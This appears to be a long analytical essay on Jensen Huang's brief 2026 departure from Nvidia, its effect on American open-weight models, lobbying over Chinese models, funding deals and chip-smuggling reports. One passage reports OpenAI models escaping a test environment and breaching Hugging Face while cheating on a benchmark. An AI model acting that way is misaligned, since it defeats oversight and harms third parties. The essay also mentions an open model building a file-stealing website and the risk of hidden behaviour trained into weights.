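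Raymond's claim also requires the smuggling concern to be a cover story, whether or not Alice Huang was a spy. One of Reuters' sources said the CIA's reporting was mainly about her role at Megaspeed and the diversion of American chips to China. Many officials considered this a greater threat than the affair. Ratcliffe has since welcomed congressional scrutiny of Nvidia's security practices, according to The News International's *CIA chief John Ratcliffe backs Nvidia investigation, warning of China's AI ambitions* (2026), even though Jensen Huang was back in office by then and the supposed plot was over.

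### Anthropic and the safety groups

The closest Anthropic has come to answering the claim is its July statement that it had never advocated a ban on open weights. Anthropic made that statement more than three months before Huang resigned. It concerns the company's policy and does not address whether Anthropic had any part in his departure.

The safety groups would struggle to give a single answer, because people who worry about AI catastrophe disagree about open models. Some regard them as an urgent danger, arguing that the safeguards a careful company builds around its own model do not protect anyone from a published one. Others, such as the blogger Scott Alexander, would rather spend their effort elsewhere. Alexander, who has written about AI risk for many years, is neutral on open weights in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*. He doubts that publishing them will be sustainable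 in the long run, but would wait for this to become clear "rather than expend effort and political capital to ban it immediately".

Alexander argues that nobody yet knows how to align AI, or make it reliably pursue what people want, so hobbyists with open models are not disrupting something the big companies have under control. If the companies did solve alignment, their models would still be about six months ahead of the best open ones, and they could use that time to warn people and prepare defences. Some safety advocates even see some good in open models that lag a little behind, because a small disaster with one might alert governments before a large one happens. Someone who held either view had little reason to want Huang removed over open weights, whatever they thought of his chip sales.

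## The claim that open models would lose money and political cover

Huang's departure could have hurt open models even if nobody plotted against him and no ban was coming. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models and so has a stake in their survival, made this case in *Open-source AI without Jensen*, published two days after the resignation. He argues that open models are a young business that cannot yet support itself, and that Huang gave it money and political protection while it grew.

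### A young business short of chips

Lambert thinks these are the years when open models have to find paying uses, so that developers have a reason to train the next generation. He sees one promising market, which he calls "ownership of intelligence". A company trains an open model further on its own data and keeps the result, so no supplier can withdraw it. Nobody knows how big this market is, partly because the most valuable uses run on private machines, where outsiders cannot count them. Lambert also wrote in October that this training takes machine-learning expertise, which makes it hard to tell how many companies will manage it.

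The other commercial attraction of open models is their price. Any company with enough chips can sell inference on a published model, so competition should push the price down towards the cost of the hardware. According to Lambert, a shortage of computing power has prevented this. Anthropic and OpenAI are buying so much that smaller inference companies struggle to get chips.

If a job costs $1 to run and customers will pay $4, a provider with idle chips can win business by charging $2, but one whose chips are already busy gains nothing from cutting its price. Lambert cites DeepInfer, a release from DeepSeek, as evidence that margins on open models can be very large. While they stay that large, he expects the closed-model companies to win, because they operate on a bigger scale and can tailor the model, data centre and chips to one another.

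Developers of open models also gain little from high margins, because most of the money goes to whoever runs the chips. Under a permissive licence like DeepSeek's, an outside provider owes the developer nothing. Moonshot requires large inference services to sign a separate agreement, which may be an attempt to get a share of that money. American developers that give their weights away therefore need other funding, and under Huang much of it came from Nvidia.

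### Huang's money

Lambert writes that Huang had been putting large sums into open models, and that this money would "very likely dry up" without him. He reasons that Nvidia depended heavily on Huang to run its business, so a successor would have to steady the company, fill customers' orders for the next 24 months and stop competitors from hiring away its staff. Lambert calls open models one of Huang's "more ambitious, founder-style bets", and a new chief executive with less authority would find such a bet harder to defend.

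Parekh made a broader version of the argument on 15 November. He described Huang as the AI industry's investor and banker, its champion of American open models against China, and its most effective spokesman in Washington. He thought each role had passed to someone less certain or to nobody.

The Financial Times' view that Huang's exit could strengthen OpenAI and Anthropic makes sense if American customers would otherwise have chosen a model that Nvidia had paid for. But the Chinese developers of most capable open models did not rely on Huang for funding, so they would have kept pressure on prices after he left. OpenAI and Anthropic would have gained much more if Washington had also restricted Chinese models, so the claim about lost money partly depends on the claim about lost political cover.

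Nvidia denied that anything would change. IT168, a Chinese technology site, reports that Colette Kress, the interim chief executive, restated the commitment to open models on the earnings call of 17 November. She said that Nvidia still planned to buy Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models. She also said that weekly traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many different models, had risen 35-fold in a year. OpenRouter carries closed models too, so the figure doesn't show how much of the growth came from open ones.

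Kress's statement is evidence against a sudden stop in spending on open models. It is weaker evidence about later budgets, because any interim chief executive has reason to promise investors continuity, and Nvidia had agreed in September, under Huang, to the Hugging Face purchase. Huang returned six days after the call, so nobody found out what Kress or a permanent successor would have spent.

### Political protection

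Lambert writes that Huang was "more than a cheerleader" and would head off problems early. His essay gives no example, but Huang's conduct in July fits the description. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *As Washington panics about Chinese AI, Jensen Huang says open-source models like*, reported that Huang was urging Washington to stop worrying about Chinese open models during an "all-out panic" about them. In an interview for Axios' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang defends Chinese AI amid Kimi panic* (2026), Huang said American companies should "absolutely" be allowed to use them. Axios points out that this set him against Trump officials and against OpenAI and Anthropic, which are Nvidia's customers.

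However, Huang had been a public champion of open models for less than four months when he resigned. On 12 July, Lambert (2026) complained in *6 months to live for open models* that they lacked a "central economic champion". Huang gave the Axios interview nine days later, and the open letter followed that week. Open models had done without a champion before, though under less pressure. The July episode also suggests that a new one can appear quickly when a large company sees its interests threatened.

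Lambert's biggest near-term worry is "sloppy regulation at the state level", followed by national rules. He sees growing financial support for candidates who want to regulate AI, and thinks many of the people involved believe open models are unsafe without knowing much about their benefits. He thinks a legislature could easily restrict open models but would find it far harder to reverse the effects, which he expects to include power concentrating in a few companies and less safety research. Because the open-model economy is so hard to measure, supporters of open models would also struggle to tell legislators what a restriction would cost.

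This is a good argument that open models need a defender, but a weaker one that the defender had to be Huang. His best-documented influence was with the president, who does not control state legislatures, and Nvidia could lobby in the states under any chief executive. If hasty state laws are the nearest danger, Huang's absence would have mattered less than if the danger came from Washington.

### One strong model or one major hack

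Lambert has warned since the summer that open models are one strong Chinese release away from a crisis. In the July essay, he described how this could happen. White House officials were reportedly discussing an executive order on open models, which he expected to cover only Chinese models and government use at first. Open models were also catching up with Claude Mythos, a closed Anthropic model known for finding flaws in software. Lambert thought the first open model to reach that level would probably be Chinese. In his scenario, a government check would flag the model, and officials would then ban it or delay it indefinitely.

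Lambert expected such a ban to last. Officials might raise the permitted level of capability over time, but more slowly for open models than for closed ones, because closed models are easier to secure and their makers lobby more effectively. Accusations that Chinese developers had used distillation to copy American models would increase support for a ban. Lambert thought a ban would be a mistake, since criminals could easily get the same model from abroad unless China banned it too. He expected a ban within about six months, or by about January 2027.

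The strong Chinese model has since arrived. On 30 October, Lambert wrote that Zhipu's GLM-5.3 was the open model that had reached Mythos's level. He describes a test in which Epoch AI, an American research group, used it to create a website that could steal files from the computer of anyone who visited in Firefox. But he wrote that more than a month after the model's weights came out, there was little public evidence that much had changed. People in the United States could still use it, so a strong Chinese model was not enough to bring about the ban he had feared.

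In November Lambert gave more attention to a second possible trigger, a major hack carried out with a popular Chinese open model. He wrote that nobody had seen one yet but that it was "a matter of when, not if". A hack takes more than a capable model. In the Firefox case, an attacker would still need a motive, and would have to put the website online and get people to visit it. For the hack to cause a crisis for open models, investigators would also have to establish which model the attacker had used, which may be difficult when closed models are finding flaws as well. Lambert guessed, though he was very unsure, that closed models had found most of the wave of serious software flaws disclosed in October.

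Lambert worries less about the damage from open models than about the political reaction to it. Earlier in October he had argued that if the weights of Mythos had leaked in April, the world would have been "more or less fine". By the end of the month he largely stood by that argument, but he was less comfortable with the word "fine" because the software industry clearly faced an expensive period of repairs. His argument is compatible with his worry about politics, since legislators could react strongly to one frightening attack even if the total damage was modest.

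Huang would matter most in the days after such an attack. Nvidia could keep paying for open models without him, but it could not easily replace his access to the president at short notice. Lambert writes that open models need "someone who will pick up the phone to abate a crisis". He suggests that the most likely allies are Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Andy Jassy of Amazon and Satya Nadella of Microsoft. They have commercial reasons to help, since Amazon and Microsoft rent out computers on which customers run open models, and Meta earns its money from advertising rather than from selling access to a model. But all three companies also have other business with the government, and none depends on open models.

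### What Nvidia gains under any chief executive

Lambert accepts at the start of his essay that Nvidia still has a financial interest in open models after Huang's resignation. If a few companies ran nearly all AI, they would buy nearly all the chips and be big enough to bargain hard and design their own, as Google and Amazon already do. Open models let many smaller organisations run AI on machines they own or rent, and hardly any of these organisations could afford to design a chip.

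Huang applied the same logic to cloud computing. Dylan Patel, who founded a chip research firm, says in Sequoia Capital's interview *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis* that Huang is financing smaller cloud companies to create a "multipolar world". Users of open models can rent chips from these companies instead of from the giants that are developing their own chips.

Nvidia also gains when people use more AI of any kind. In March, the Taiwanese technology newspaper DIGITIMES reported that Huang gave the example of DeepSeek R1, an open model whose release had encouraged people to build applications and so increased demand for chips and energy. *Nvidia’s $6b open-weight push highlights China’s AI pressure, signals US rethink* (Tao, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes the analyst Chen Jing making the same point. Chen reads Nvidia's recent spending as a response to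 competition rather than a change of belief. If so, the spending should continue without Huang, because the competition would remain.

Some open models also run better on Nvidia's chips than on its competitors'. DeepSeek's models contain sections called experts, only a few of which process any one word. Patel says DeepSeek designed these experts for Nvidia's Hopper chips, and that Google's chips run the model poorly as a result. A company that adopts such a model has a reason to buy from Nvidia, while a model designed for a competitor's chips would give it a reason to buy from that competitor. Nvidia therefore has a reason to develop open models itself as well as to encourage other people's. In August, Liang (2026) wrote in *Nvidia bets on open models to lift GPU usage* that Huang was turning the company from a supporter of open AI into a builder of it, shortly after it had spent $6 billion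 on technology and engineers from the start-up Poolside.

This interest might not have kept Nvidia's funding for open models at the same level, for two reasons. First, some of Nvidia's important customers sell closed models, and a cautious chief executive might not want to pay for their competition. Second, the benefit comes late. While chips are scarce, an additional buyer adds little to this year's sales, so Nvidia gains mainly in later years, when chips are plentiful and its largest customers have alternatives. A new chief executive under pressure to show quick results could agree with Huang's reasoning and still spend less.

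Nvidia's interest is also broader than Lambert's. An American company that runs Moonshot's Kimi on Nvidia chips is worth about as much to Nvidia as one that runs Nemotron. Nvidia would probably have kept opposing a ban on Chinese models under any chief executive, since lobbying costs little and a ban could reduce its sales. It had less reason to keep spending billions of dollars on American models, the spending Lambert most wanted to protect.

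### Patel's objection about talent

American open models may lack talented researchers more than they lack money. Patel made this objection on a podcast recorded after Huang's resignation, and Lambert quotes it with approval. When Jordan Schneider, who hosts the podcast ChinaTalk, asked why nobody in the United States simply spent a few billion dollars on an open model better than Kimi or DeepSeek, Patel replied, "It's not money, it's talent, man." He said the most talented researchers mostly work at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta's TBD lab, while the rest are spread over about a hundred start-ups. He thought Moonshot's researchers were probably as skilled as those at the leading American labs and lacked only computing power and customers.

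Patel's evidence is that DeepMind, Meta and the developer of Grok have regularly fallen behind the best Chinese labs while spending more. This shows that money is not enough. But Patel also lists DeepMind and Meta among the places where the most talented people work, so his evidence does not quite show that they lack talent. Something else must matter too, such as how well a lab uses its people. Patel adds that an American lab will not win without an advantage in scale, which costs money.

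Nvidia's record partly supports him. Lambert writes that Nemotron had strong people and the right level of ambition but had not yet succeeded, and that Huang "on many metrics was still losing". He says Inkling 2 Small, from the start-up Thinking Machines, was the best Western open-weight model in some time but was still far behind Kimi K3.1 Pro. Four weeks before the resignation, his newsletter Interconnects published an article on Meta's new models subtitled "US open weights are back!" Several American companies were therefore making progress on open models, but none had caught up with the Chinese leaders.

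If Patel is right, Huang's departure hurt American open models less than Lambert suggests in his remarks about funding, because the money might not have produced a leading model anyway. But money and talent are hard to separate. The Poolside deal brought Nvidia about a hundred engineers, and Lambert thinks a movement's leaders are the best at attracting talent, as Huang had begun to do. Start-ups with good researchers also need investors, and Lambert asks whom Mira Murati, the head of Thinking Machines, will call when she needs to close her next funding round.

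Lambert's remedy is for a US company to publish an open model as good as the best closed ones. This seems to conflict with his October statement that open models were never meant to compete at the very frontier and are valuable for cheap inference and for letting companies own and adapt a model. In his July essay, he explains that he wants one anyway because an American open model as capable as the Chinese ones would stop politicians from treating open weights as something only China produces, often by copying. From his first day back, Huang could argue against a ban, but he could not supply that model without the researchers to build it.

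## How much of the defence of open models rested on Huang

All three claims about the resignation assume that open models were unusually dependent on Jensen Huang. ZeroHedge's claim assumes that he was holding back restrictions, Raymond's that he was worth removing, and Lambert's that his money and protection were hard to replace. His lobbying is easier to assess than his spending because most of the lobbying took place in public over two weeks in July 2026.

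### The quarrel over Kimi K3

On 16 July China's Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which could compete in some coding tests with Fable 5, then Anthropic's most advanced public model. Quiroz-Gutierrez gives the price of a million tokens (words or pieces of words) of output as $15 for Kimi K3 and $50 for Fable 5. Another popular Chinese model, DeepSeek V4, cost 87 cents. American companies, including the maker of the coding tool Cursor, were already turning to Chinese models to save money.

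White House officials reportedly considered using executive power to require American companies that used Chinese models to guarantee the models' security and accept liability for any breach. They feared that China could use the models for surveillance, and that cheap competition could threaten American developers. *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the administration was also discussing an outright ban with a small group of advisers. Michael Kratsios, a White House technology adviser, accused Moonshot of building Kimi K3 by distilling an American model.

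Huang replied to all this in an interview with Axios on 21 July. He said the idea that the models could give the Chinese government a back door was a "misconception", because users download them and can set their own guardrails. That is a good answer to the fear of sending data to China, but a weaker one to the fear that a developer could train hidden behaviour into the weights. Huang also said openly that wider use of AI would sell more Nvidia computers.

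Huang was not the only executive to object. On 23 July, the day before the open letter, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told journalists that "having more models is a good thing", though Forlini notes that he avoided explicitly opposing a ban. She suggests that OpenAI was worried about the government deciding which models a company may offer. OpenAI would have had that worry without Huang, because it had needed to work closely with officials before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol in late June, a few weeks after the administration had effectively forced two Anthropic models off the market.

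### The letter of 24 July

Huang shared the letter in his first post on X. He wrote that the world needs "both frontier closed models and frontier open models", a line he had also used in the Axios interview in other words. The text, which Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) reproduces in full, compares open weights with the open-source software of the 1980s and makes four requests of policymakers:

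1. Give start-ups and researchers more access to computing power.
2. Invest in shared training assets, such as datasets, tools and ways of evaluating models.
3. Avoid "premature restrictions on open models" that would stifle competition or push innovation overseas.
4. Treat distillation as a normal technique, and deal with unlawful copying of closed models through targeted legal and commercial measures.

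The signatories admitted that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", but argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that outsiders can find flaws in a model they can examine.

The letter does not mention China, Moonshot or Kimi K3. Huang had said three days earlier that Americans should be free to use Chinese models, but a company could sign the letter without agreeing with him. A signatory could even support banning Chinese models from government work, or restricting all open models once there was evidence of serious harm, since such a restriction would arguably no longer be premature. The wording helped to attract signatures, but it also makes their number weak evidence of how many companies would have defended Kimi K3.

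Lichtenberg (2026), in *Jensen Huang just used his first ever X post*, counted about 25 signatories on the first day, among them Microsoft, Meta, Palantir, IBM, Hugging Face and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. OpenAI and Google were absent that day but signed over the weekend of 25 and 26 July, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*. The list on Microsoft's website has since grown to 273 names.

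Many of the 273 benefit from Nvidia's goodwill. CoreWeave and Lambda, for example, rent out Nvidia's chips. But AMD and Intel compete with Nvidia, and Google and Amazon design their own chips, so these four had no reason to sign as a favour to Huang. Software companies such as Replit wanted cheaper models. Michele Catasta, Replit's president, told Forlini that Chinese models could "apply some price pressure" and that banning them would set "an awful precedent". Forlini was sceptical of the high-minded language on all sides and thought every company involved had a business interest in preventing a ban. If she is right, most of them would have kept that interest after Huang left.

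### The alliance and the visit to Washington

On Monday 27 July Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of companies that wants regulators to treat open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities". The founding members included Thinking Machines, Elon Musk's SpaceXAI and more than 25 others. Thinking Machines does not appear on Microsoft's copy of the letter.

The alliance had a recent example to support its case. Earlier in July, OpenAI models had broken out of a test environment and breached Hugging Face's systems while trying to cheat on a benchmark. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack records, commercial closed models refused to help for security reasons, so its staff used open models on their own machines. This shows that a defender can need an open model in an emergency, but it does not settle whether open models help defenders more than attackers overall. Anthropic's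 chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote the same day that they seemed at least as likely to help attackers more.

When Huang went to Washington on 28 July, he discussed open models with Mark Warner, the Democratic vice chairman of the Senate intelligence committee, according to the Washington Examiner's *Nvidia CEO tries to quell concerns over open-source AI models and China* (2026). His lobbying therefore extended beyond the president's party, which matters more now that the Democrats have won both chambers. The Straits Times' *Nvidia’s CEO Jensen Huang defends open-weight AI models* (2026) reports that lawmakers conceded open systems would be hard to control, and that some doubted anyone could reverse the trend towards them. Those who already thought a ban would fail would probably not have needed much persuading to oppose one.

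Huang also had weaknesses as an advocate. Lichtenberg points out that Xi Jinping, the Chinese president, had claimed the cause of openness for China in a speech in Shanghai a week before the letter. Huang himself had said that China would win the AI race, and his praise for Chinese models put him closer to Beijing's position than to OpenAI and Anthropic's. That was awkward for a campaign about American leadership, and the spying allegation in the autumn made it more awkward.

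### Washington with and without Huang

No ban followed the July campaign. Over the summer the administration told leading developers that it would not put open-weight models through its voluntary safety tests, which Reuters called a win for supporters such as Nvidia. The campaign may well have contributed, but Huang's part is hard to separate from everyone else's because officials inside the administration were arguing for open models too. Axios noted in July that David Sacks had publicly championed them as a White House adviser. Kratsios also publicly supported American open models, although he had accused Moonshot of copying.

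The best evidence for Huang's personal importance comes from his return. Reuters reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that Trump and Vice President JD Vance intervened with Nvidia's board partly because they saw Huang as the protector of American open-weight models (*Huang's return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront in Washington*, carried by AsiaOne, 2026). The White House did not comment on this connection.

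If the report is accurate, the president and vice president thought open models needed Huang, which supports the premise of all three claims. It also undermines the forecast of a crackdown, because leaders who would press Nvidia's board to bring him back to protect open models were unlikely to restrict American ones as soon as he left. On 24 November, the day after the reinstatement, a White House official told Reuters that strong support for open-weight models was the administration's "clear and long-standing policy". The official had an obvious reason to describe the policy as steady, but the statement may be true of American models, since the talk of bans and liability in the public record from July concerned Chinese ones.

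The same distinction appeared during Huang's absence. In the week the board refused to take him back, two Republican House committee chairs, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, urged the administration to keep Chinese open-weight models out of government agencies and their contractors' work. They also asked it to give American developers of open-weight models more computing power, which is close to the letter's first request. Reuters reported the same week that the administration was considering a rule requiring American companies to disclose their use of Chinese models.

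While Huang was out of office, American open models had influential supporters in Washington, including some of the politicians most hostile to China. Chinese models had fewer. Huang was unusual in defending both, and he did so while officials were discussing how to limit the Chinese ones. His departure therefore put Americans who use Kimi or DeepSeek at greater risk than those who use Nemotron. That is a large risk, because most capable open models are Chinese.

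Some other signatories also spoke up. On the day Huang resigned, Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, wrote on X that his company would keep defending open source whatever happened. After Huang's return, Reuters quoted Luther Lowe of Y Combinator, a fund that backs young start-ups, as saying that political trouble for Huang and Nvidia could be "a harbinger for a crackdown on open weights". Lowe was warning that Huang matters, not offering to take over his role. Neither man has nearly as much access to the president as Huang does. They also had little to resist in those eleven days, since no restriction on American open models came up for a decision.

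Huang resumed the argument on 1 December, in a closed session with members of the House of Representatives. EconoTimes' *Nvidia CEO Huang Calls for Support of Open-Source AI Models* (2026) reports that he wanted Americans to be able to use both open and closed models, provided these were rigorously evaluated, had suitable safeguards, and complied with American law and national security requirements. 刘's *黄仁勋呼吁支持发展开源人工智能模型* (2026), a report for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, adds that he wanted all Americans, rather than a few companies, to have the freedom to build AI. He also promised that Nvidia would comply fully and unconditionally with export controls.

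These conditions are more cautious than anything in the Axios interview. The July letter described openness as making evaluation easier, but in December Huang treated evaluation as something a model should pass before people use it, which is closer to the mandatory testing that Anthropic wants. He may have softened his position because the investigations had weakened him, or chosen his words for an audience worried about security. It is unclear from the accounts of the session who would do the evaluating or whether he mentioned Chinese models. If he now avoids defending them, they have lost some of his protection even though he is back.

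### What Nvidia had committed

Lambert describes Huang as "flooding the zone with funding", but gives no total. Nvidia's announced deals provide a few firm figures.

| Recipient | Announced sum | What Nvidia gets | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | $12.9 billion | Ownership of the company, once the purchase closes | IT168 |
| Poolside | $6 billion | A non-exclusive licence to its technology | Le Fil IA |
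| Safe Superintelligence | $5 billion | A stake in the company and a long-term customer | Forlini |

The Hugging Face deal would be the second-largest acquisition in Nvidia's history, according to IT168's *英伟达最新表态* (2026). More than 18 million developers and 200,000 companies use the site. *Le départ de Jensen Huang jette un doute* (2026), Le Fil IA's machine-written summary of a TechCrunch article, notes that the purchase had not closed when Huang resigned. The Poolside licence is non-exclusive, so Poolside can keep using and selling the same technology.

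Nvidia's investment in Safe Superintelligence, a secretive start-up led by OpenAI's former chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, should not count as support for open models. It gives the start-up access to ten times as much computing power, and Forlini explains it as a way to secure a customer. It is still a useful comparison, because it shows that Huang also made an investment of similar size in a company with no evident commitment to publishing weights.

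The Hugging Face and Poolside deals together cost $18.9 billion. Nvidia's revenue in its latest quarter was $115.8 billion, a figure EconoTimes also gives, so the two deals cost about fifteen days of revenue. Nvidia could have afforded them under any chief executive, but a cautious successor to Huang might not have wanted to make another.

These sums are also a poor measure of what Nvidia spends on new open models. Buying Hugging Face gives Nvidia the site where people share models, and most of the price goes to Hugging Face's shareholders. To train Nemotron, Nvidia pays researchers and, above all, uses chips that it could otherwise sell. None of the three deals shows how much this costs. Lambert's forecast that the money would dry up covers both kinds of spending. If Nvidia had abandoned the purchase of Hugging Face, the site would have remained independent and probably kept running, but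 cutting Nemotron would have left fewer American models to put on it.

### Open-model work under Kress and after Huang's return

Colette Kress announced no cut or pause to Nvidia's open-model work during her eleven days as interim chief executive. On the 17 November earnings call, she restated the plan to buy Hugging Face, said the two companies would expand the platform together, and called Nemotron the most widely used American open model on OpenRouter. No analyst asked directly about the purchase, so she did not have to say whether anything could still stop it.

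There was some reason to doubt that Kress shared Huang's enthusiasm for open models. The Information's *Interim Nvidia CEO Colette Kress Has Tried to Tame Nvidia’s Riskiest Bets* appeared just after her appointment, and its headline describes the kind of executive Lambert was worried about. But Kress had been chief financial officer since 2013, and restraining expensive bets is part of that job. Her record as a check on Huang does not show which bets she would have dropped as chief executive, and she may not have considered open models among the riskiest.

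Eight days after Huang's return, Nvidia announced open models at its Washington conference. They included Nemotron 3.5 Decision, a small model that makes quick choices for AI agents, and models for robots, self-driving industrial vehicles and biology. Nvidia also said that new cybersecurity companies had joined the Nemotron Coalition, whose partners contribute data and expertise to Nvidia's models. Nvidia plans to release Nemotron 4 Super, the most prominent name in coverage of the event, in early 2027.

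The work behind these announcements must have been under way before Huang resigned and continued while he was gone, because nobody trains and tests a family of models in eight days. The announcements therefore shouldn't be credited to his return. The launch shows that Kress had not cancelled the work, but it gives little idea of what a successor would have started, because Huang had started this work.

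### Amazon, Thinking Machines and Reflection

Several American companies other than Nvidia released open models in the autumn of 2026. The start-up Reflection AI released Beam on 5 October. Thinking Machines released Inkling 2 Small on 5 November, a week before Huang's resignation, and Amazon released Ergo on 1 December. If American open models depended on Huang's support, these releases should look weak or rely on Nvidia.

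Ergo is the most informative of these. It has about a trillion weights, and Lambert (2026), in *Podcast #21*, calls it the best American open-weight model in a while. He puts it at about 38 on the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis's index of model ability. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a much bigger Chinese model, scores in the low 40s, GLM-5.3 perhaps in the low 30s, and Inkling 2 Small around the same as GLM-5.3. Lambert gave these figures from memory, so small differences mean little. But on these numbers Ergo has passed GLM-5.3, one of the leading Chinese open models, and is a few points behind Kimi K3.1 Pro. Two and a half weeks earlier, Lambert had described the best Western model as far behind Kimi K3.1 Pro.

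Ergo surprised Lambert and his co-host, Florian Brand, because Amazon had shut its advanced AI laboratory in July. Lambert thinks Amazon wants cheap models for the same reason as Nvidia, but Amazon has its own chips, so it can support such models without wanting Nvidia to prosper. Amazon's chief executive had also told investors that customers wanted a good open model and were worried about long-term dependence on China. This demand gives Amazon a reason to keep supporting open models that is independent of Huang.

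The timing of Ergo's release proves less than it seems to. Amazon must have decided to build the model well before 12 November, while Huang was still the public face of the cause, and it released the model after he had come back. His campaign may have encouraged the decision, since Amazon signed the letter. Amazon also closed an AI laboratory in July, and it could lose interest in open models just as suddenly. Still, Ergo is stronger evidence against ZeroHedge's "last man" headline than Amazon's signature was, because training a model of that size costs much more than signing a letter.

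Amazon released Ergo under a revenue-sharing licence, which Brand says is becoming more common. Such licences generally let people download the weights but require some commercial users to pay the developer a share of what they earn from the model. Ergo also has an acceptable-use policy, so it is more restricted than a model under a permissive licence. Lambert wants to know whether the arrangement brings in significant revenue, because he thinks this will decide whether such releases last. If it does, open models could start to pay for themselves and would need a patron like Huang less. Otherwise, they will depend on the few companies that can afford to give models away for other reasons.

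### Eleven days and a training budget

The commentators' tone changed quickly. Lambert subtitled his 14 November essay "A decapitation". On 2 December he opened the podcast by asking whether American open models were back, and the episode's list of topics referred to Huang's absence as "Jensen's blip". Brand said that everyone in the United States seemed to be releasing models. Their mood had changed more than their argument. Lambert had forecast what would happen without Huang, so the forecast no longer applied once Huang returned. Parekh, who called Huang the industry's "Kingmaker" on 15 November, had made a similar conditional claim.

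Neither forecast got a fair test, because funding for AI research changes slowly. Nvidia made the Hugging Face and Poolside commitments before Huang resigned, and breaking them would have added to its legal trouble and bad publicity. Its financial year runs to the end of January, so the whole episode fell within a year that Huang had planned.

If Kress had secretly decided on her first day to halve the budget for open models, Nemotron 3.5 Decision would still have appeared in December, and Nemotron 4 Super would probably have come out early in 2027, perhaps a little late, because Nvidia had already done much of the work. Outsiders might first have noticed the cut a year later, when the next generation was smaller than expected or did not arrive. Even then, they could have blamed a chip shortage or the loss of a few researchers.

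## What the DeepSeek chip reports show

On 12 November, the day Jensen Huang resigned, The Information published the article that ZeroHedge used to assign blame. *Alice Huang’s Companies Invested in DeepSeek, Promising Nvidia Chips* cited three people with direct knowledge of the matter and reported that a network of companies tied to Alice Huang had recently invested in DeepSeek. The companies wanted closer ties and, according to the headline, promised Nvidia chips.

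### An investment and a promise

The article's headline and summary do not mention a delivery, a number or type of chips, or a date, and no correction accompanies them. Accounts from three people with direct knowledge are a reasonable basis for believing that the companies invested, because a firm and its shareholders know who bought shares. They are a weaker basis for believing that DeepSeek got any chips, because the investors could have failed to keep a promise that all three people described accurately.

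The promise makes sense as a way to get DeepSeek's attention, since DeepSeek had plenty of investors. It first took outside money in 2026, in a round that raised $7 billion, according to China Money Network's *DeepSeek Pauses Funding Round After Viral Comments on US-China AI Competition* (2026). In October it raised nearly $16 billion more, and The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* lists leading Chinese technology investors and powerful state-backed institutions among the contributors. But DeepSeek wanted more computing capacity, and American export controls limit how much it can buy with that money. Most of the other investors could not offer a supply of Nvidia chips.

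It is unclear which round Alice Huang's companies joined. If it was the first, they probably gained little influence over what DeepSeek trains or whether it publishes its models. The Decoder's *deepseek takes outside money for the first time* reports that investors in that round had no voting rights and could not sell their shares for five years, with an exception for China's state-backed AI fund.

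Alice Huang had reportedly made a similar offer before. China Money Network's *Nvidia Chip Pitch Tied to China Scrutiny as Alice Huang Cited Alibaba* (2026) summarises a Financial Times report that she and a business partner, Kang Wei, sought money in early 2025 for a data centre in Southeast Asia. Two investors they approached said the pair had assured them that getting Nvidia chips would not be a problem. One person familiar with the talks said the pair had named Alibaba as a client. This makes the DeepSeek promise more believable, because access to chips was already part of how she raised money. But a promise is poor evidence of delivery, since people looking for a deal have reason to sound confident about their supplies.

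DeepSeek does not appear to have responded publicly to the November report. It also stayed silent in July, when it paused talks about new funding after posts quoting its founder, Liang Wenfeng, on Nvidia chips spread online. Bloomberg had not confirmed that the remarks were genuine.

### The shipment figures

The Information had already described a much larger trade in *How Jensen Huang’s Yearslong Ties to Alice Huang Enabled $7 Billion-Plus Nvidia*. It traced the relationship between the two Huangs back to at least 2023 and reported that their rapport had helped move at least $7.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips toward China. Tom's Hardware's 10 November summary of the investigation, *Alice Huang reportedly instrumental in securing over $7.5 billion of Nvidia AI*, puts the number of chips at 240,000. Most were H100s and H200s, which are older and less powerful than Nvidia's Blackwell chips.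 They moved through a "labyrinth" of companies around Shanghai Century Litong, which had links to Megaspeed.

Dividing the value by the quantity gives about $31,000 per chip, within the range buyers have commonly paid for an H100. The two numbers are therefore consistent, but this does not confirm either, because the reporters may have calculated one from the other.

Other published figures are smaller, mostly because they count different things. Tom's Hardware mentions an earlier accusation that Megaspeed had smuggled $2 billion worth of chips, but that figure covers one company rather than a network. The New York Times has put purchases by a Megaspeed affiliate at $4.8 billion or more. Those chips did not necessarily go to China, since a company can buy chips for a data centre in Malaysia and leave them there. According to *Alice Huang chip network* (Stanciuc, 2026), the Times also traced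 $3.6 billion of Chinese state money to firms tied to Alice Huang's family. That figure measures financing, some of which may have paid for chips counted in the other totals.

These figures could all be true, because The Information's total is a minimum and covers many companies. Adding them together would be a mistake, because the same chip could be counted as a purchase, a shipment and a state-funded purchase.

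The total also does not show how many of the chips moved illegally. Tom's Hardware calls them banned, and the United States prohibited sales of both models to China for most of the period. But in December 2025 Trump allowed Nvidia to sell H200s there, so whether an H200 moved legally depends on when it was shipped and whether the seller had a licence.

The Financial Times has published the most detailed account of how the trade worked. Its reporters used hundreds of company filings and more than a dozen sources, as Stanciuc describes. In March 2023 the US government put Inspur, one of Nvidia's largest server partners in China, on its entity list, which restricts what American companies may sell to it. The listing did not cover an American company that Inspur partly owned, and that company changed its name to Aivres and kept trading with Nvidia. Some of Inspur's Chinese clients turned to Century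 Huatong, an online gaming group that had begun investing in data centres. People familiar with the plan said it used an offshore shell company presented as a "neocloud", a small cloud business that rents out AI chips. The Financial Times adds that the companies involved did not necessarily know about the whole arrangement.

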